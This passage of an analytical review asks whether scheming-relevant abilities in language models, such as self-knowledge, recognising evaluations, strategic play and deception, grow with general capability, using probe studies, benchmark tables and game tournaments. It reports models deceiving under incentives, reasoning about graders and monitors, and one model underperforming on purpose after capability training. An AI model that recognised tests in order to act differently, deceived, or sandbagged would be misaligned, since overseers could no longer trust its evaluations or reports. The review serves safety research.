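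The researchers also compared models with three groups of people: engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The median model scored higher than the best group on social awareness, but on self-awareness the lowest-scoring group was 50.6% ahead of the median model. Part of that gap comes from a test of recognising one's own writing. People always succeeded at it in a pilot, so the researchers gave them full marks. The comparison suggests that self-awareness lags behind other abilities in present models, but it doesn't show whether self-awareness is catching up.

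### Facts about training and deployment

Someone who believes that one general ability raises the others could reply that most of these tests measure the wrong kind of self-knowledge. A system could scheme without knowing its exact chance of solving a programming task or how often it gives in to users, but it would need to know that it is a language model, that people rate its outputs in training, and that its developers test it before release.

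This point has some merit. Such facts are true of most AI systems, so a model can learn them from general knowledge about AI. A model that can only describe a typical AI assistant still knows that developers monitor such assistants, but it must also know that it is an AI assistant. Blandfort and Pawar's results are therefore compatible with the argument by Ngo and colleagues that situational awareness is general knowledge applied to oneself.

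The little direct evidence available mostly suggests that self-knowledge improves with capability. GPT-4 already did well in the earlier test of knowledge about its own architecture and training. Two AwarenessBench tests cover similar facts, and both draw on the older Situational Awareness Dataset. One tests whether a model understands what it is, for instance whether it needs to eat three meals a day. The 18 models scored 62% above chance on average, or about 81% correct on a two-way choice. The other covers the model's present situation, including whether it is being tested. Scores on both generally rose with the overall awareness score, although each test is a small part of it. A model that can answer such questions may still not use the knowledge unprompted.

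But the reply covers only part of what scheming needs. Some relevant facts vary by deployment, such as who reads the outputs and whether anyone keeps a record. General knowledge can suggest what is likely, but the model has to learn the rest from its surroundings. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could infer some of these facts by examining the limits of its own knowledge, but the models they trained did not manage this sort of transfer.

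A scheming system would also have to choose when to act, and for that it would need to predict whether it would succeed. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at predicting their own success. Caution could partly make up for poor predictions, as it did for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the contract experiment, but a cautious system would also pass up deceptions that would have worked.

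How well models predict their own success on programming tasks may be a poor guide to how well they predict their success at deception, since solving a problem differs from fooling someone. Barkan and colleagues propose asking models to estimate their chances of success before they try to slip hidden behaviour past a monitor. If stronger models made better forecasts on that test, it would support the general-ability view more strongly than any result so far.

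## Whether recognising a test improves with model size or training

Of the four scheming-relevant capabilities, test recognition has the boldest published claim of a link with scale. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that evaluation awareness rises predictably with a model's number of parameters. Later papers still repeat the claim, including *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). But two studies from June 2026 found a much weaker link with size, and sometimes none. One tested more sizes per model family than the 2025 paper, and the other tested more models.

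*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### What a linear probe measures

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A linear probe is a simple rule for reading one piece of information from those numbers. Chaudhary and colleagues took their recipe from an earlier study of a single 70-billion-parameter model. They started with 203 pairs of short prompts, in which one version fits a test and the other fits real use. One question, for example, asks the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and the two versions end in opposite answers. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the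 activations over the test versions and over the real-use versions, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar a_\ell^{\,\text{test}} - \bar a_\ell^{\,\text{real}}}{\lVert \bar a_\ell^{\,\text{test}} - \bar a_\ell^{\,\text{real}} \rVert}$$

A new prompt's score is how far its activations point in the direction $v_\ell$, averaged over its words. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per word, with averages of (3, 1) for test prompts and (1, 1) for real ones. The direction is then (1, 0), so the score is the average of the first number. A prompt whose words average (2.6, 4) scores 2.6, which is closer to the test prompts' average of 3 than to the real prompts' average of 1.

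The researchers scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some typical of tests and some typical of ordinary use, such as a request for a lecture on project planning. They computed the AUROC at every layer and kept the layer where it was furthest from 0.5 in either direction, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 separates the two classes as well as one with 0.7, but ranks them in the opposite order. Even if a layer held no relevant information, its AUROC on 400 prompts would typically differ from 0.5 by 0.02 or 0.03, and picking the best of many layers increases that difference a little more.

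A good probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The model could carry a clear trace of "this looks like a test" and never act on it, or be unable to report it when asked.

### The power law and the family left out

Chaudhary and colleagues studied 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that the distance $d$ of the best AUROC from 0.5 follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

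$$d = a N^k$$

On such a curve, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. If the factor were 1.3, an AUROC of 0.65 would become about 0.70 with ten times as many parameters and 0.75 with a hundred times as many. The curve must flatten eventually, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5. The paper's text gives neither the exponent $k$ nor a measure of how well the curve fits.

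The evidence for the curve is weaker than the number of models suggests. The paper names only ten models in its four families, and the other five may be Qwen models that the researchers left out of the main analysis. Gemma 3 accounts for five of the ten, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 for two sizes each, and GPT-OSS for one. Two sizes can only show a rise or a fall, so the shape of the curve comes from Gemma 3 and from comparing families, which also differ in their training data and methods. The largest Gemma 3 model also departed from its family's pattern across layers.

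The researchers excluded the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous, and they cited earlier reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Their appendix shows that awareness in the Qwen models did not rise with size. Dropping a family partly because it breaks the pattern makes the pattern look more general than it is. The researchers also applied their criterion unevenly. They treated the largest Qwen model's strongest signal, at layer 2, as a sign of contamination, but kept the largest Gemma 3 model, whose signal peaked at layer 3.

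### More sizes and no common curve

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied nearly the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from real use. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
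|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers as the models get larger. With 400 prompts, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.024, so the drop from 0.792 to 0.690 is probably real, but the recovery could be noise. In Gemma 2, both AUROC and accuracy fall steadily with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues counted reversed signals, but Manek did not and reported the highest AUROC, so part of the fall in Gemma 2's AUROC could come from layers that separate the classes the wrong way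 round. This would not explain the fall in accuracy.

Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, no model's continuation came close to the original ending. The prompts were also less predictable to every model than similar text, whereas memorised text would be more predictable. These checks can't rule out that the models had been trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general, but they remove the specific reason for leaving Qwen out.

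The other June study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It includes probe results for 36 models of up to 14 billion parameters, obtained with the same recipe on part of the same dataset. Its AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, 0.860 at 1 billion parameters and 0.696 at 3 billion, nearly match Manek's. Its Gemma 2 results contradict Manek's, with AUROC rising between 2 and 9 billion parameters from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base models and from 0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-tuned ones.

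Across all 36 models in their table, the rank correlation between size and the best layer's AUROC is 0.00, and the highest AUROC belongs to a 1-billion-parameter model. A link might still appear among larger models, since Chaudhary and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. But this sample, which is larger and more varied than theirs, shows no trend over the size range where most of their models lie.

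### Asking the model instead

In their main test, Nayan and colleagues had each of 37 models read 500 chat transcripts and judge which came from tests and which from real use, rather than using probes. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human readers in the earlier study that supplied the transcripts.

Larger models were slightly better at recognising tests, with an AUROC about 0.07 higher for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, which is the gain expected from making a model 5 to 270 times larger. Switching on a model's reasoning mode made no reliable difference.

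Nayan and colleagues conclude that training matters more than scale, but their probe results suggest a more limited reading. Among the 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in the probing table, AUROC rose with instruction tuning in only four, and the average change was about zero. Instruction tuning therefore improved the models' answers without reliably strengthening the internal signal that the probes measure. One likely reason is that a base model has learned only to continue text, so it may label a transcript badly whatever information it holds, and instruction tuning teaches it to answer the question. In that case, part of the gain is in following instructions rather than in recognising tests.

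### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Format does not reliably show whether a message is a test. A student may paste a multiple-choice question into a chat window for help with homework, and a tester can write a test as a casual message full of typing errors. In most collections of transcripts, though, tests look like tests and real use looks casual, so a model can do well at telling them apart by format alone.

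To separate format from purpose, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which both the benchmark-style and the casual prompts included tests and real use. Most of the apparent ability to recognise tests disappeared. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance. These two models had relied on format. They were right on over 90% of tests written in benchmark style but on almost none of the real requests written that way. The best score, 0.622, came from a Gemma 3 model with only 1 billion parameters. The small advantage of larger models on ordinary transcripts may therefore reflect sensitivity to format.

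A scheming system could recognise tests by their format alone, just as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests without understanding them. This method fails once testers change the format, and it would also lead the system to mistake some real requests for tests.

Probes held up better than the models' answers on the format-controlled prompts. For ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, so some information about a prompt's purpose remains. AUROC didn't rise consistently with size. Among the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, it was 0.745 at 1 billion parameters, 0.673 at 4 billion and 0.728 at 12 billion.

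Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their answers less when the researchers presented a harmful request as hypothetical, real or graded (a rank correlation of −0.79, and −0.77 after controlling for size). Detection on ordinary transcripts did not correlate significantly with detection under format control (−0.18) or with the probe signal (−0.11). About 35 models is too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.2 with the probe signal, but enough to rule out one of 0.5. In Manek's smaller table, the rank correlation between probe AUROC and accuracy when asked is −0.26.

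Much of the disagreement between the three studies follows from this. Chaudhary and colleagues measured an internal signal and compared a few sizes, mostly across families. Manek measured the same signal at more sizes within a family and found that the trend was not consistent. Nayan and colleagues report a gain of 0.07, but for stated judgements about transcripts whose format reveals much of the answer. These quantities are not interchangeable, so evaluation awareness can rise with size on one measure and not on another, much as the answer for calibration depended on the choice of metric.

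### From parameters to capability

Even a firm result about size would not show whether test recognition tracks general capability, because models of nearly the same size can differ greatly in capability, as Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Instruct did. Size is especially hard to interpret for models that use only part of their network for each word, as many of the most capable systems do.

None of the three studies covers the largest models either; they stop at 70, 32 and 32 billion parameters. Developers of leading closed models generally don't publish sizes or let outsiders read activations, so researchers have to ask those models whether they think they are being tested.

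In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models, eight of them closed, recognise tests. Each model read 746 transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to arise naturally. They computed the AUROC from the share of answers that pointed to a test. In each of the three closed families, the newest model did best.

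| Developer | AUROC, from oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The four open models, all from December 2025 or later, scored between 0.78 and 0.81. These results are the best evidence that frontier models are getting better at recognising tests, and they favour a link with general capability, since newer models are usually more capable. But Li and colleagues ordered the models by release date and did not compare their scores with a capability index. No published study appears to have compared the evaluation awareness of frontier models with the ECI or a similar index.

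Comparing models released at about the same time helps a little, because it removes most of the shared trend. Developers released seven of the 12 models between January and March 2026. The four closed ones scored 0.83 to 0.89, and the three open ones scored at most 0.81. If the closed models were also more capable, this gap would be consistent with a general ability, but seven models in two groups are weak evidence. The order within the closed group is also uncertain. On the full set, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88, but on a smaller validation set Opus scored 0.90 and Sonnet scored 0.91.

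Li and colleagues found two biases about as large as the differences between many of the models. Questions chosen because they worked well for one model worked less well for others, which lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on the style of the model that had written a real-use transcript. Judges from every model family found transcripts by Claude models more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. They chose the questions separately for each model and developed a correction for style, but the AUROCs in the table don't include that correction.

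Format is also a confounder, because tests in the collection are mostly chats (315 of 413), while many of the real-use transcripts are coding sessions in which the model uses tools (145 of 333). A rule that ranked every chat as more test-like than every coding session would score about 0.60. The frontier models did much better than that, but nobody has yet given them prompts that vary format independently of whether they are tests or real use.

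Models disagreed about one transcript in which the user asks for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and adds that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified it as a test, treating the remark about grading as decisive. GPT-5.4 classified it as practical, reasoning that real work also has review criteria. GPT-5.4 was wrong, but it is not obviously less intelligent than the other two models.

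### What happens to one model during training

Following a single model through its training keeps size constant. Heidari and colleagues did this with two open models, Olmo3 7B and 32B, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. A probe could already separate tests from real use in the base models. Its AUROC rose after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and changed little in later stages. This fits the view that training on ordinary tasks strengthens test recognition. However, the test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the real ones from user chats, so the probe may again have detected differences in format.

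Heidari and colleagues also had another model judge whether each response showed signs of awareness. For Olmo3 32B, the share that did rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. For the 7B model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, then fell slightly to 3.2%. Awareness in a model's response was nearly unrelated to what the probe detected in the same prompt, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of all six models.

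A much larger rise occurred during the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined a stage before any safety training, in which the model practised tasks and training reinforced whatever earned a high score, with the aim of increasing capability. Over this stage, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

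Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked at where this came from. The training had included no alignment tests, so the model could not simply have become familiar with them. Longer reasoning didn't explain the change either. In a scenario about falsifying logs, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the length of reasoning stayed about the same. The model's mentions of alignment tests stayed at zero on capability tests. More recent training runs at OpenAI showed a similar increase in metagaming, the paper's term for reasoning about how the model's behaviour is graded or monitored.

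This is a serious difficulty for the view that each ability needs its own training, because nobody trained o3 to recognise alignment tests. A defender could reply that developers trained this ability by accident. A model rewarded by automatic graders benefits from working out what they reward, and a habit of looking for the grader could carry over to alignment tests. The training records partly support this reply, because explicit reasoning about "reward" and searches for a grader both increased across the scenarios. On either account, evaluation awareness rose without anyone intending to train it, which is what matters for a forecaster. The accounts differ on whether it would also rise if capability were increased in another way, such as by training on more text.

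However, the rise from 2% to 20.6% measures the model's propensity to mention being tested, and the early model may have recognised the tests just as well without saying so. One experiment suggests that it did. Researchers told the model that it was being tested and that a high score would block its deployment, and its mentions of the test rose sharply over training. There was no such rise when they said that a low score would block deployment. The model had the same information about the test in both versions, so the increase was in its tendency to reason about the test when the consequences gave it a reason to.

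Later training can also lower the measured rate without lowering the ability to recognise a test. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses in the log scenario but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the scenario with deployment at stake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the fall happened because the model stopped reasoning this way or because it stopped writing it down.

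*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, a post on the study with Apollo Research, describes a smaller experiment in which a version of o4-mini was trained against scheming and then given further capability training. Before the capability training, it never underperformed on purpose in 600 attempts at the deployment scenario. Afterwards it did so 14 times, often while reasoning about how someone would grade it. This is a change in one model's behaviour, but capability training was the only thing added.

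Developers can also make a model better at recognising their own tests. During the later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentions of being in a test rose from 20% to 80% on one set of scenarios. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, Anthropic found these scenarios "very similar" to ones it had used in training. Recognising familiar tests shows little about how well a model would recognise unfamiliar ones. The increase is therefore better evidence for an effect of specific training than for a general ability, the reverse of the o3 result.

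OpenAI has versions of o3 from many points in its training run, and testing them could answer the question more fully than any comparison of finished models. It could give each version the transcripts from *EvalDetectBench* and a set of ordinary benchmarks, then check whether the AUROC rises with the general score. If the AUROC stayed flat while mentions of testing increased tenfold, the training would have made the model more inclined to talk about tests without making it better at recognising them.

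## Whether strategic reasoning and skill at deception follow general capability

How often a model attempts deception is different from how skilled it is at deceiving, just as a model that mentions tests more often is not necessarily better at recognising them. Skill, which draws on strategic reasoning, is the chance that an attempted deception works. Many experiments measure only the rate of attempts, because counting lies is easier than finding out whether anyone believed them.

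### A murder game with four models

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had language models play a text version of the party game Mafia. The players search a house for the key that lets them out, and one of them is secretly a killer. After a murder, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to banish. The four models, all from OpenAI, were GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in order from weakest to strongest on academic benchmarks. O'Gara ran each combination of killer and innocent players 50 or 100 times. The table gives the share of games in which the killer lost the vote, so a lower number means a better deceiver.

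| Innocent players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared four models as killers, in six pairs, against each of four kinds of innocent player. The more advanced killer did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons. It did better in all 16 that compared a GPT-3 model (Ada or Curie) with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but in only two of the eight that compared Ada with Curie or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. If we average each killer's four figures, the rank correlation between capability and avoiding banishment is 0.6. The earlier formula for a shared trend gives the same value for two generations of two models whose order is reversed within each generation. With 50 games, a percentage near 50 has a standard error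 of about seven points, so the reversals may be noise. But all the evidence for a link comes from the gap between generations.

Success also depended on whom the killer had to fool. As the killer, Ada lost the vote in 32% of games against copies of itself and in 66% against GPT-4. When the killer and innocents were the same model, the killer lost the vote in 32%, 56%, 43% and 26% of games, from the weakest model to the strongest, with no clear trend. A better deceiver does not necessarily succeed more often if the people or systems it must fool improve too.

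### How SocialGym rates models

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) reports a much larger tournament, with ten models and 22 games. The models range from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 18 competitive games count towards the ratings. When two different models meet in a game, the one with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win. In team games, one model plays every seat on its team, and the two models in each pairing play each side equally often.

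A Bradley–Terry model then finds the ratings that best explain these results. If models $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

This is the familiar logistic curve, with the opponent's rating in place of task difficulty. The average rating is 1000, and the fit pulls a model's rating towards 1000 when it has played few games. In games with hidden roles, GPT-5-mini is rated 1139 and Qwen3-1.7B is rated 857. The 282-point gap means GPT-5-mini should win about 84% of their encounters. The ratings only compare these ten models with one another, so they don't measure how well any of them would deceive a person.

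### Hidden-role games follow the overall ranking and matrix games don't

In hidden-role games such as Werewolves, a minority of players conceal their identities while the majority try to identify them. Of the five families of games, this one produces the ranking closest to the overall ranking. He and colleagues report the highest and lowest correlations in the table, and the other three were calculated from their published ratings.

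| Family | Example | Rank correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | Werewolves | 0.96 |
| Social strategy | Survivor | 0.87 |
| Matrix games | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.55 |
| Bluffing | Liar's Dice | 0.47 |
| Economic | Bargaining | 0.04 |

Some of the 0.96 correlation is automatic, because hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive episodes. However, these ratings also correlate at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and at 0.76 with GPQA, neither of which is part of the tournament. With ten models, the 95% interval around 0.81 is roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The models also differ greatly in size, which tends to raise any correlation.

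In a matrix game, each player picks from a few options and the combination of choices determines the payoffs. Gemma 3 4B came second in these games, and Gemma 3 12B, a larger model from the same family, came last. Their ratings of 1055 and 889 imply that the smaller model should win 72% of the time. Two random halves of the matrix-game data give nearly the same ranking, so the result isn't just noise. He and colleagues suggest that current training improves general reasoning more than strategic play. Another possible reason is that some matrix games leave little room for skill. Nobody can reliably beat an opponent who plays Rock-Paper-Scissors at random, so an erratic weak model may do as well as a strong one with a plan.

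The bluffing games are stronger evidence because players must conceal what they hold. Gemma 3 4B came third in them, and Gemma 3 27B came last. But a low rating can reflect the goal a model pursues as well as its skill. In Sheriff of Nottingham, Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often took payments that earned them more gold than the alternative but earned their opponent even more, and only relative gold decides the winner.

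Even the hidden-role ratings are a weaker measure of deception than they seem, because they combine skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deceivers. In Resistance, a few Spies hide among the honest players and try to make the group's missions fail. GPT-5-mini is rated 1296 as an honest player and 1076 as a Spy, while Qwen2.5-3B is rated 603 and 1050. The two models are almost equally good Spies, and nearly all of the difference between them is in catching Spies. The pattern varies by game, but a study that reported only one rating for Resistance could mistake skill at detection for skill at deception.

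Keeping a secret is closer to what scheming needs. He and colleagues measured it in two games as the share of rounds in which a team kept its shared word or place secret. Both measures correlated strongly with FANToM, a test of what characters in a conversation know and believe (0.85 and 0.91), but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This hints that secret-keeping is partly separate from general knowledge, but with ten models the confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The strongest models were also inconsistent. In Chameleon, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but they named it in the later discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively.

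### Tests that nearly every model passes

Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B in two games against other models. In Cheap Talk, a restaurant adviser earns a commission if the client chooses the restaurant that suits him less. In Peer Evaluation, a model whose instructions describe it as misaligned must persuade another model to approve it. Pham recorded how often the models chose to deceive and how often the deception worked, and the two rates can differ widely. In some settings of the restaurant game, models without instructions to deceive did so in half of the trials or fewer, but succeeded 95 to 100% of the time when they did.

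All four models chose deception in every round of Peer Evaluation, and three of them succeeded every time. These results show that the skill exists, but not whether it rises with capability. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve with a difficulty of 120 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.2. Models with an ECI of 140 and 150 would succeed 98.2% and 99.8% of the time. Both would most likely score 100% in 20 rounds, although the weaker model's failure rate is seven times as high.

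When three of four models tie at the top score, which researchers call a ceiling effect, the rank correlation between score and capability depends only on the fourth model's capability rank. The correlation is 0.77 if that model is the least capable of the four, 0.26 if it is the second least capable, −0.26 if it is the second most capable and −0.77 if it is the most capable.

In Peer Evaluation that model was Llama 3.3, which had to persuade GPT-4o, while the other three had to persuade Llama 3.3. Its lower score may therefore reflect a more sceptical evaluator. The samples were also small, with about 20 to 40 rounds per model, and 20 successes in 20 rounds are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. A harder test, with the same stronger evaluator for every model, could reveal differences between the models.

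### Frontier models in newly generated games

One way to avoid ceilings on scores is to keep making harder games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards, and chose 50 of them. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches. Each pair played every deal twice with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck. A model's strength is its average advantage over the other models, in chips per game.

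| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (last of twelve) | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

Newer and larger models generally won, as we would expect if one general ability raises the others. Near the top, the order is much less clear. Claude Fable 5.1, which joined the tournament in September 2026, was no stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played in the spring. If skill at the game closely followed general capability, we would expect Fable 5.1 to win clearly, because its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had the highest ECI in Epoch AI's table from early September. The intervals are wide enough to hide a gain of about 0.2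 chips per game, but that is small compared with the three-chip gap between the top and bottom of the ranking.

Part of the reason may be another ceiling effect. For 27 of the games, the researchers could compute an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Five frontier models broke even against it, the best possible result, so games like these can't separate them. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models widened from 3.3 to 5.6 chips, but the strengths of the top six still overlapped.

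These games also test only part of strategic reasoning. The strongest models led the weakest by the most in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds, and by less where it depends more on who the opponent is. Models that wrote more about the opponent in their reasoning didn't win more in the games that seemed to require such reasoning. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that single deals without memory leave little chance to adapt to an opponent. A scheming system would face the same overseers repeatedly, so the tournament leaves out much of what scheming would require.

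### Strategic skill and general indices

Shadarevian and colleagues also had ten of the models play six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models' strength in the betting games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their strength in the new games. After controlling for LMArena ratings, the correlation was still 0.90, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.00. This looks like evidence for a strategic ability separate from general capability.

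But one general ability would produce the same result if LMArena ratings measured it poorly. They may well do so. Across 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), LMArena ratings correlated at only 0.75 with the Intelligence Index, a general capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Suppose that a single ability lies behind all the scores, and that it correlates at 0.975 with strength in both sets of games and at 0.75 with LMArena ratings. The two sets of games then correlate at $0.975^2$, or 0.95, and after controlling for LMArena the correlation is

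$$\frac{0.975^2-(0.975\times 0.75)^2}{1-(0.975\times 0.75)^2} \approx 0.89$$

In *Frontier Lag*, LMArena ratings agreed more closely with the ECI, at 0.918 across 53 models. Using 0.918 instead of 0.75 lowers the result only to 0.75. The games therefore measure something stable that LMArena ratings don't capture, but it may be ordinary general capability. Another tournament result also supports that explanation. Models of similar strength chose the same move in identical situations more often than models from the same company did, so their shared choices came more from their level of strength than from their developer's training.

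*AI GameStore* (2026) tests models on games that people play. Its overall ranking correlated at 0.94 with the Intelligence Index, a general index, but it included only seven models, and the games cover memory and physical reasoning as well as social reasoning. The social reasoning scores correlated at 0.82 with MMToM-QA, a test of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know and believe. Because the two tests measure similar skills, this correlation provides little evidence about general capability.

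Theory of mind matters here because deceiving someone on purpose requires an idea of what they will come to believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews tests of this ability and reports that larger models score higher, including on questions written from scratch so that models could not have memorised them. But small changes to a question can make models fail. In a classic question, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 answered such questions correctly but failed when the bag was transparent. Later work that Keller and Eisenmann describe traced many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, because models often answered correctly once the text stated that the person could see inside. Rising scores may therefore partly reflect better knowledge of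 the physical world. Scores also vary by type of question, as *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found with 22 models and 46 types of test.

Overall, skill at strategic games rises with general capability across models that differ widely in capability. Among models of similar capability, the studies either show no reliable ranking or include too few models to find one. Concealment, the skill closest to scheming, has the least evidence, and the best of that evidence is ambiguous.

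### How often models deceive

*DecepEval* measures how often models deceive, using 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds a reason to deceive, such as a reward, a penalty for missing a deadline, a conflicting goal or a lack of checks. The tasks cover reporting tool results, writing code, and long processes in which the facts change. Another model, Claude Fable 5, reads the full record of each attempt and classifies whether the tested model misrepresented the information it had. On 100 samples, its judgements matched those of human volunteers 97% of the time.

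The table gives deception rates for six of the nine models, without the added reason and then with it.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% → 45.5% | 11.1% → 27.3% | 5.5% → 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% → 36.2% | 22.2% → 68.1% | 53.1% → 78.6% |
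| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |

The researchers compared these rates with one Artificial Analysis benchmark score per family as a measure of capability: τ³-Banking for tool use, SciCode for coding and Briefcase for long processes. In tool use, stronger models generally deceived less when they had a reason to. In coding, they tended to deceive slightly more. In the long processes, five of the nine models deceived in at least 94% of the tasks with an added reason, so too many of the rates were again near the maximum to show any relation to capability.

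Across all nine models, deception rates with an added reason in tool use have a rank correlation of −0.13 with those in coding. If general capability strongly raised or lowered a single tendency to deceive, we would expect the same models to have high rates in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest rate in tool use but the second lowest in coding, and Claude Sonnet 5 has a low rate in tool use but the highest in coding.

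The developer seems to matter as well as the task. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had rates of 64 and 68% on the coding tasks, compared with 32 and 27% for the two GPT models. *DecepEval* reports that Claude and GPT models of similar coding ability differ in this way. The weak upward trend in coding may therefore partly reflect how Anthropic trained two of the nine models. On the long tasks, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar capability scores but rates of 94 and 48%.

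None of these numbers measures skill at deception, because the tasks don't require anyone to be deceived. The judge has the facts and the whole record, so it counts clumsy lies that a real recipient would catch as well as convincing ones.

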